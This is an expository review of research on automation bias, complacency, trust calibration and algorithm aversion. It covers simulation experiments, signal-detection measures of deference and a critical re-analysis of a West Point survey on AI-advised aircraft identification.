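# Automation Bias and Overtrust in Human-Machine Teams: Evidence from Simulation Experiments

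## What automation bias is and how it is studied

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Suppose an operator must decide whether an aircraft on a screen is friendly or hostile, using a guide to three features (the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail). All three match the friendly type, but an AI adviser labels the aircraft hostile. An operator who switches to "hostile" because of the label has shown automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a very similar task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Operators can also make the opposite error: according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct reading that it was civilian.

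Armed forces already make decisions of this sort with decision-support systems, software that offers information or recommendations a person may accept or reject. The United States has the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Its machine-learning models pick out objects and attach confidence scores to possible targets. For a confirmed target, it suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human then orders the strike or seeks further approval, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Defense Department officials credit it with helping them find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), or about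 one every three minutes. A person stays in the decision partly because national policy in countries such as the United States calls for human oversight of the use of force. Someone also has to answer for the result, and RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) makes the general point about AI that existing law depends on identifying a human being with intent and control. The person is also there to catch mistakes, which in current AI tend to look plausible.

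### Errors of commission and omission

People do not always check a machine's output for mistakes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared cases from driving, aviation and air defence and concluded that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent every accident. A person who fails to correct the machine makes either a commission error, by acting on its wrong recommendation, or an omission error, by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

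In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka described a desktop flight task in which participants could make both omission and commission errors. Participants watched a set of gauges while an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. An omission error occurred when a gauge entered its red zone, the aid gave no alert, and the participant did not respond. A commission error occurred when the participant followed a recommendation that the gauges contradicted. Commission errors were strange because the instructions had made clear that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not.

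A person may make a commission error because they never looked at the other evidence, or because they looked at it and gave it less weight than the machine's advice. Skitka treated these as rival explanations, and which one is right matters to designers. Moving the gauges to the middle of the screen might help someone who is not looking at them, but it would do little for someone who has read and discounted them.

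Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. The definition concerns how people monitor the system, so a complacent operator may go months without an error if the system happens to be right. Appropriate checking depends on reliability, so an operator who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing attention sensibly. Complacency leads most directly to omission errors, because an operator who has stopped watching the gauges will not see problems the system misses.

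These ideas come from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had automated more and more of the work of flying, reasoning that human error caused many accidents. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether the automated aids were also producing new kinds of errors, and called what they found "automation bias". They described it as using the machine's cue as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that replaces vigilant searching and thinking. The bias is easier to understand given that the aid is right most of the time and following it saves effort.

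In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out a broader vocabulary. They distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it, often after too many false alarms) and abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this will affect the performance of the people who work with it. The last category is a useful corrective, since "bias" suggests that the operator is at fault. Many later authors use "automation bias" for any over-reliance, including complacency, so two studies of automation bias may have measured different things.

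### Trust and reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a machine and then watch how they use it, and the two measures can differ. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It defines reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on the system.

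People can also rely too much on an aid they underrate. Participants in Skitka's flight task thought the aid was less reliable than it was, but still made errors by following it. On a questionnaire, they would have scored as slightly distrustful.

Overtrust is trust in a machine that exceeds what it can do in the situation at hand. Trust calibration is how closely trust matches the machine's actual reliability, and the match can be good on average but bad in each case. For example, software might identify aircraft correctly 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 65 per cent in haze, with both conditions equally common. An operator who expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time in all weather would be correct on average, but would overtrust the software in haze and undertrust it in clear weather. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust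 rises and falls with the machine's capability.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when the advice is right or known to be better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model next to the true results, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus. The model forecast better than people did, yet those who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person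 who makes the same mistake.

Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not opposite ends of one scale. Although a person cannot both defer heavily to a machine and reject it, someone who does not defer may be using its advice well rather than showing aversion. A group can also show both errors, if some members follow bad advice and others reject good advice. The group's average rate of agreement with the machine would not show this.

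### Advisers and teammates

Everything so far concerns a machine that advises one person, who then decides. Since about 2020, more of the research has dealt with machines that work as members of a team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a move from studying automation to studying autonomy. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025), a human and a machine are a team when they depend on each other's work and the machine acts with some independence. *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese) adds that the machine must fill a role of its own, and counts 76 experiments and other empirical studies that meet the criteria.

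*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) uses missions in which a crew of three photographs targets with a remotely piloted aircraft. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reports back once the picture is good. In some crews, the pilot is a computer program. The program flies the aircraft rather than giving recommendations for someone to accept or reject, and the other two crew members depend on it.

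Such a crew can fail even when nobody believes anything false. For example, the pilot may know the altitude the photographer needs, but the message may arrive after the aircraft has passed the target. Researchers use "pushing" information to mean sending a teammate what they need before they ask, and "pulling" to mean having to ask for it. Before running their experiment, Cooke and colleagues predicted that their program would do better working independently than as a team player, and they expected bad timing in pushing and pulling to be one of its weaknesses. The standard remedy for overtrust in an adviser is to give people a more accurate picture of the machine's reliability, but that alone would not make the message arrive sooner.

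### Four kinds of experiment

Almost all of the evidence comes from simulations, since studying teams doing real work is slow and expensive, as Verhagen and colleagues note. They also criticize the gap between this research and practical use, and say that researchers build test programs, use them once or twice and then abandon them, which makes results hard to compare. Most of the studies use one of four designs.

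In a simulator experiment, a person performs part of a real job on instruments that the researcher controls. In Skitka's flight task, for example, participants kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported their position as they passed points on a map, and monitored the gauges. The researcher decides when the automated aid will be wrong and knows the right answer each time. The researcher can also present the same events to people without an aid, to learn whether the aid caused the misses or the gauges were just easy to forget. The drawback is limited realism. Skitka's participants were students earning course credit, who flew for a little over an hour and could not crash.

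A synthetic task environment keeps the roles and dependencies of a real job and leaves out much of the rest. The drone missions above are the standard example. *Acquiring Team-Level Command and Control Skill for UAV Operation* (Cooke, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006) places such environments between the artificial tasks common in laboratories and field conditions, which researchers often cannot control. Experimenters at separate consoles can cut a communication channel or add an unexpected target, then trace how the disturbance travels through the crew, which is impossible in studies of lone operators. But each crew of three counts as a single team, so samples tend to be small, and the findings about coordination are partly specific to the job being imitated.

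In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. This lets researchers test machines that nobody has built yet and separate what people believe about a teammate from what the teammate does. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, told some drone crews that their third member was a synthetic agent and told others that it was a person at a remote location. The third member was always human, so any difference in how the crews behaved could be put down largely to the label. The method depends on people believing the story, and mostly they do. Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues, in *Vero*, had human actors pose as an AI teammate on video calls, speaking in their own voices behind an animated figure, and about 92 per cent of 168 participants took it for a technology. Greussing, Gaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Researching interactions between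 humans and machines*, list the drawbacks: the hidden person brings human biases to the part, the deception raises ethical problems, and the sessions take a lot of labour. Another drawback is that an actor with a script will not make the mistakes that real software makes, so the method is a weak guide to how people handle such mistakes.

A scenario survey describes a situation, or shows a picture of one, and asks for a decision. Such surveys are inexpensive to run with many participants. The aircraft task took the West Point cadets a median of 12 minutes, and 236 of them completed it. An earlier survey had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Samples of this size let researchers vary several things at once, such as whether the advice comes from an AI or a human analyst, how well tested the source is, and whether the advice is right. Skitka also used written scenarios to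 present the machine's report and the gauge readings side by side with equal prominence, so that a participant who sided with the machine could hardly have overlooked the gauges.

A survey leaves out the rest of the job. Greussing and colleagues warn that people who respond to prepared material are often spectators with nothing to interact with. The aircraft task is more interactive, because respondents commit to an answer, see the advice and may then change their minds, with seven or ten seconds to study each aircraft. But they have no second task competing for their attention and no long, quiet watch. Respondents are also directed to every aircraft and asked about it, so the survey can catch commission errors but has almost no way to produce omission errors, in which the machine gives no alert and nobody raises the problem.

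## How deference to a machine is measured

The simplest measure of deference is how often a person agrees with the machine, but when both are accurate, they will often agree even if the person never sees the machine's answer. A cautious operator may also call many aircraft hostile with or without the software. To tell whether someone defers too much, researchers need a standard for how much weight the machine's advice deserves, which signal detection theory provides.

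### Sensitivity and threshold

The theory treats the person and the aid as two detectors. Each receives noisy evidence about whether a signal is present (here, a hostile aircraft) and answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. A "yes" is a hit if the aircraft is hostile and a false alarm if it is not. A "no" is a miss if the aircraft is hostile and a correct rejection if it is not. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile aircraft that the detector calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of friendly aircraft that it calls hostile. Two numbers then describe the detector:

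d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the detector distinguishes signals from noise, and a detector that guesses has a d′ of 0. The threshold, c, is negative for a detector that leans towards "yes" and positive for one that leans towards "no". An aid that flags 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of friendly ones has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. If its makers lowered the threshold, it would flag more hostile and more friendly aircraft, but d′ would stay the same. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies this framework to the choice between engaging a target and aborting, where the human and the automated classifier may differ in both sensitivity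 and threshold.

The best threshold depends on how common signals are and on what each error costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give it as

β* = U × (1 − P) / P

where P is the probability of a signal and U is the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. β expresses the threshold as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence must be if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly before the operator should say "hostile". When hostile aircraft are rare, β* is high and the operator should demand strong evidence. When a miss would be disastrous, β* is lower.

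### How far a warning should move the threshold

A warning from the aid raises the probability of a signal, so it should lower the operator's threshold. If the aid has hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the operator should multiply the optimal threshold β* by F/H after a warning and by (1 − F)/(1 − H) after silence.

A count of commission errors alone cannot show that someone deferred too much, because even an ideal operator follows some false alarms. In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, the operator and the aid each have a d′ of 1, signals are as common as noise, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The aid's threshold is set so that it warns of 79 per cent of signals and 42 per cent of noise. On a scale where zero lies midway between typical noise and a typical signal, the operator's best threshold is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after a warning and 0.31 when the aid is silent.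 The operator should therefore treat evidence of −1 as noise when working alone but as a signal after a warning. The ideal operator would go along with 79 per cent of the aid's false alarms.

Over-shifting means moving the threshold further than the aid's accuracy justifies. Meyer and Kuchar measure it as the ratio of the actual to the ideal gap between the operator's thresholds after a warning and after silence, with both thresholds expressed as logarithms of β. The ideal gap depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the operator's skill or the consequences of errors. A ratio of 1 means the operator gives the aid the right weight. As the ratio rises above 1, the operator's own evidence matters less, until the pair performs like the aid alone, while a ratio near 0 means the pair performs much like the person alone. In the example, an operator who lowered the threshold to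 −3 after a warning would accept more than 99 per cent of false alarms.

Even perfect weighting of the aid's advice improves detection only a little. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, together they reach at most 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the person and the aid make independent errors, and in practice both often look at the same data.

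Meyer and Kuchar conclude from a review of earlier experiments that people give too much weight to poor aids and too little to good ones. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found both errors in one experiment. Eighty students sorted products as intact or faulty, first alone, with an average d′ of 1.79, and then with an aid. With a weaker aid (d′ of 1.05), their average fell to 1.6, although they could have ignored the aid. With a stronger aid (2.6), it rose to 2.0, which was not reliably better than working alone. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right raised the average with the stronger aid to 2.5, slightly below what they would have scored by copying the aid every time. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also reports that people strongly underused an aid with a d′ of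 3.

### Compliance and reliance

The threshold moves in two directions, and Meyer gave each its own name. Compliance is acting when the machine warns. Reliance, in the narrow sense used in research on alarms, is staying passive while the machine is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer calculate them as

compliance = c (unaided) − c (after a warning)

reliance = c (after silence) − c (unaided)

In the example above, the ideal operator has a compliance of 0.63 and a reliance of about 1.0. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. A sensible operator would base compliance on the share of warnings that are correct (the positive predictive value) and reliance on the share of silences that are correct (the negative predictive value). False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

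Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 per cent of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

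The miss-prone aid reduced only reliance. Participants who used it tracked the target less well than those with the perfect aid, evidently because they kept checking the gauge, and they overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures that the aid missed. When the aid did warn them, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as participants with the perfect aid.

The false-alarm-prone aid reduced both compliance with its warnings and reliance on its silence. Participants took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true warning, and still went along with 35 per cent of the false ones. They also did worse at the tracking task while the aid was silent, although its silence was always right and they could have ignored the gauge. They detected failures less well (d′ of 2.04) than people with no aid (3.03). Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, and may make people distrust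 the whole system. With about eight people in each group, the size of these effects is uncertain, but two earlier drone simulations had similar results. In one of them, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the instruments that the aid was supposed to watch for them.

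A person can also follow a warning after checking it, which is not deference. An experiment that records only the final answer would count this as the same behaviour as following the warning blindly. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) separated blind following from cross-checking in a meta-analysis. People followed warnings blindly more often as the positive predictive value rose, and blindly relied on the absence of a warning more often as the negative predictive value rose. They cross-checked more when the aid performed worse.

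### A worked example with rare targets

Suppose 1,000 aircraft appear on an operator's screen and 20 are hostile. With the 95 per cent hit rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate given earlier, the aid flags 19 of the hostile aircraft and 49 of the 980 friendly ones, 68 in all. It classifies 95 per cent of aircraft correctly, yet 72 per cent of its flags are wrong because friendly aircraft far outnumber hostile ones.

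Operator A overrules 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones. Operator B overrules 30 per cent of the wrong flags and 2 per cent of the right ones. Neither acts on unflagged aircraft, so both miss the one hostile aircraft that the aid failed to flag. The table gives the average results.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags accepted, of 49 | 9.8 | 34.3 |
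| Right flags overruled, of 19 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Agreement with the aid's flags | 40% | 78% |
| Commission errors as a share of wrong flags | 20% | 70% |
| Commission errors as a share of all flags | 14% | 50% |
| Commission errors as a share of all aircraft | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Aircraft correctly identified | 98.7% | 96.4% |

A report could truthfully give B's rate of commission errors as 70 per cent or as 3.4 per cent. Only the 70 per cent figure is the chance that B will follow the aid when it wrongly flags an aircraft. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to deference, since someone who called every aircraft friendly would be right 98 per cent of the time, more often than B.

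B catches about 1.5 more hostile aircraft than A but also calls 24.5 more friendly ones hostile, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm. Apart from this difference in caution, A's d′ among flagged aircraft is 2.1 and B's is 1.5, so B is worse at telling right flags from wrong ones, as one would expect of someone who looks at them less carefully.

### Is an aid below 70 per cent reliability harmful?

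The choice of denominator also affects a well-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had produced a statistically significant benefit, a statistically significant harm or neither, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability (the share of its judgements that were right). The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77.

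Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65 per cent, with an interval of 39 to 72. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of the joystick-and-gauge experiment. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossing point. Aids with similar reliability also had very different effects. Some that were 60 per cent reliable seriously harmed performance, while one that was 67 per cent reliable greatly helped people in an artificial visual search.

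An aid's measured reliability depends on which correct rejections researchers count. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability passed the 65 per cent mark when they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, but not when they counted none of them. Leaving out correct rejections would likewise lower the reliability of the aid in the worked example from 95 per cent to 28 per cent.

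A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how well people do unaided. The weaker aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment was right 70 per cent of the time, and it harmed the students' performance because they were right about 80 per cent of the time on their own. It might have helped people who found the task harder. The 70 per cent cut-off is best read as a rough average from a small, mixed set of laboratory tasks.

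### The West Point percentages

Kahn and colleagues surveyed West Point cadets and report automation bias in 3.9 per cent of trials for cadets and 9.0 per cent for comparable members of the public. These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of rounds, which gives roughly 519 rounds with AI advice. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580.

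The paper's statistical model uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. It puts the rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, about twice the headline figures. This denominator still includes cases where a person's first answer was already wrong and the AI's advice matched it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 10 per cent of the time, and the public about 35 per cent. These are rough estimates because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the cadets' rate is lower whichever denominator is used.

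The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues define a case as rejecting correct advice, and count 229 cases among cadets and 718 among the public, or 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of the same totals. The survey randomized whether the advice was right, so about 258 of the cadets' trials and 796 of the public's should have had correct advice. People would have had to reject it about 90 per cent of the time to produce these counts. But they can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so they would have been wrong in only about 60 of those 258 trials. The count must therefore include many trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the person kept it.

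If so, 45 per cent is not a rate of aversion, and it cannot support the paper's finding that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The near-identical figures for the two groups also don't show that they were equally averse. Going by practice accuracy again, cadets would have rejected correct advice that contradicted them about half the time, and the public about 80 per cent of the time. The cadets' figure rests on so few trials that it could easily be off by ten points or more, but the published totals may hide a real difference between the groups. The paper's figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice are also inconsistent. Its tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent.

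### What a sound measure needs

An experiment should record the person's answer before the advice arrives, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether the person followed the advice or already agreed with it. The West Point survey recorded first answers, which made it possible to recalculate the aversion rate using only trials in which the AI disagreed. However, people who have committed to a first answer may defend it more than they would in normal work. Wiczorek and Meyer avoided this problem by measuring each person's unaided threshold in a separate block of trials. This method gives an average for each person but does not show which decisions the aid changed.

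A condition without the aid shows which errors people would have made anyway. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants raised more false alarms when the computer prompted them wrongly than when it gave no prompt, so the extra false alarms can be attributed to the prompts. The West Point survey also had rounds without advice, but respondents could not revise their answers in those rounds, so the survey could not measure how many people, if any, would change their minds simply because they got a second chance.

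The advice must also be right in some trials and wrong in others, and the researchers must report the proportions. If the advice were always wrong, an operator who rejected every flag would score perfectly, but doing the same in the worked example would let all 20 hostile aircraft through.

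## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

A person who checks a reliable machine will nearly always find that it was right. Suppose an operator must answer a radio and update a map while using software that labels aircraft and gets one label in 50 wrong. At first the operator compares every label with the picture. Almost every label is correct and radio messages are piling up, so the operator starts checking only one label in ten. Over the next 500 labels, the software makes about ten errors. The operator probably sees at most one of them, and has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none. Unless the operator learns of the other errors later, they have no reason to check more often.

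*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposes a general model of both. In the model, the machine's reliability and consistency, the operator's attitudes and the workload together determine how far the operator's attention shifts away from the information needed to check the machine. This shift has no visible consequences while the machine is right, so each uneventful period encourages the operator to check even less, a process known as learned carelessness. Noticing a failure brings the operator's attention back. The model treats omission and commission errors as partly the same problem, because an operator who no longer watches the gauges will miss a fault that the machine does not flag and will also lack the information needed to recognize a wrong recommendation.

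Experiments show clearly that people get worse at catching a machine's failures when the machine performs steadily and they have other tasks to do at the same time. The model's claim that carelessness builds on itself is harder to test, because researchers would have to follow the same people's checking for weeks, and most experiments last an hour or two. It is at least plausible that simple learning produces this loop, in which case people may stop checking without deciding to. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a simulated network that learns by association reproduced the decline in monitoring and several related findings.

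### The founding experiments

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants flew a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine detected a constant 56 or 88 per cent of malfunctions for some participants, and alternated between those two rates every ten minutes for others.

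Participants using an automated routine with constant reliability detected about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, against about 82 per cent for those using one whose reliability alternated. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. Average reliability was the same in both conditions (72 per cent), so the difference came from whether it varied. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability, so the gauges were easy enough to read. People missed most of the routine's failures when they also had other tasks and its reliability was constant.

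Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missed failures do not prove that anyone checked too little. Even operators who look at each gauge as often as they should will miss some events that begin and end between looks. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how often the operator should have looked, and the 1993 experiment had none. It showed that people detect fewer failures when the automation's reliability is steady, but not whether participants were wrong to divide their attention as they did.

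In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator instead of students. At several points the automation failed to carry out a change to the flight, such as a new altitude, and the instruments showed the failure. Pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, though the engine's readings stayed normal and no other fire warning appeared. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

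The pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. That statement and their false memories count against the idea that they had weighed the conflicting evidence and chosen caution, although an engine fire is so dangerous that shutting down quickly on weak evidence might be sensible. The experiment had no group of pilots flying without automation, so it cannot show how many of the missed events the automation caused.

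*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 students on a flight task with a joystick and gauges. Half had an automated aid that was right 94 per cent of the time, and half had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time. These rates cover only the rare moments when the aid failed, so they are little help in predicting which group would do better over a long flight with a better aid.

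Later reviews broadly confirm the effect but find it smaller and less dependent on multitasking. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled trials of clinical decision aids and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found that the bias also appeared in people with a single task when the machine's output was complicated to verify. This calls into question the standard view that the bias appears only when several tasks compete for attention. Accepting the output saved these people mental effort, even though they had nothing else to attend to. Parasuraman and Manzey's account therefore fits people handling several tasks, such as pilots in a busy cockpit, better than people with one question to answer.

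Wrong advice also seems to hurt performance more than missing advice does. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a flawless aid in a simulated process plant. The aid then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. People who lost the aid became slower and somewhat less accurate, while those who received the wrong diagnosis became much less accurate. Inattention alone doesn't obviously explain this difference, because both groups had the same chance to fall out of practice at reading the plant's instruments.

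### Not looking, not noticing and discounting

Skitka gives two explanations for commission errors, that people don't look at the contrary evidence or that they discount it. They may also look at the evidence without taking it in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and still pull out. All three causes lead to the same final answer, so telling them apart requires a record of what the person looked at and some test of what they understood.

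In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, so the computer logged every reading they opened. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis. This gave them the standard Moray and Inagaki had asked for, at least for how thorough a check should be. Participants generally opened fewer readings than a full check required, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Participants whose training had included failures of the aid checked more.

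In later experiments with the same kind of simulation, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people opened all the readings they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, from inattentive processing of readings that the person did open, or from active discounting of readings that the person understood. Researchers can identify incomplete checking well from a click log, but to separate inattention from discounting they depend largely on what people can report afterwards, and such reports can be unreliable, as the false memories of Mosier's pilots show.

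Eye-tracking shows where someone looked but not what they understood. It has still produced good evidence that looking at an indicator is not enough to understand it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots often failed to look at the indicators that showed what the automation was doing. At other times they looked at an indicator but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

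Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, repeated the 1993 design with the gauges in the centre of the screen instead of at the edge. People using automation with constant reliability still missed many failures, while those using automation with alternating reliability did not. This also suggests that people didn't miss failures simply because the gauges were out of the way, though the experiment had only 12 participants and did not record their eye movements.

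Discounting evidence that contradicts the aid can be reasonable. If the aid is right 94 per cent of the time and the person misreads gauges 10 per cent of the time, siding with the aid when the two disagree is usually the better choice. This justification did not apply to Skitka's students, because their instructions described the gauges as always accurate.

### When it is reasonable not to check

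Checking takes time and effort, and a person who verified everything would get little benefit from the machine. A check is worth making when

p × q × L > k

where p is the probability that the machine's output is wrong, q is the probability that a check would catch and correct the error, L is the cost of the error, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose an aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a check takes 30 seconds and catches 80 per cent of errors. A person would then make about 62 checks, or 31 minutes of work, for each error caught. That is too much for a misfiled document and very little for an aircraft wrongly labelled hostile. If the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent, each caught error would take more than five hours of checking.

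The right amount of checking therefore falls as a machine improves. The formula assumes that checks do no harm, but a person who checks will sometimes overrule a correct output. The value of p should be the chance of error in the case at hand, so an operator who knows that software makes more errors in haze should check more in haze and less in clear weather.

Even a person who reasons well can misjudge whether to check, for two reasons. They may have a poor estimate of p, since someone who rarely checks sees few errors. They may also do all the work of checking but suffer almost none of the harm from a mistake. In a targeting cell, the operator spends the extra minutes checking, while the people who would die in a mistaken strike have no say in how many. An organisation that wants more checking may have to lower k, by making evidence easier to reach, or make errors matter more to the person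 who could catch them.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua used the same trade-off to argue that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a person decides whether to hire a candidate after seeing a machine's signal about the candidate's quality. The person can follow the signal or investigate further. Investigating always reveals the right answer but uses up a fraction C of the value of a correct decision, so the person should do it only when the signal leaves a chance of error greater than C. If C is 0.1, they will investigate when the machine has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong but not when it has a 6 per cent chance.

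When the machine is more precise, more of its signals fall below the cut-off, so the person investigates fewer candidates and misses some errors that investigating would have caught. Mistakes are most common when the machine is somewhere between useless and perfect, because with a useless machine the person investigates everyone, and a perfect machine makes no errors. This argument assumes that a person who investigates always gets the right answer. Extra checking can then never make a decision worse, so the model implies that even unjustified distrust of the machine improves decisions.

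Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters had practice rounds with feedback. The analysis used the final 32 applications, for which recruiters received no feedback, and left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

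Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure effort as well as accuracy. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate followed its recommendations more often, spent less time on each application and opened fewer sections than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. The difference was clearer for time than for sections opened. This fits the prediction that people put in less effort when they think the machine is better.

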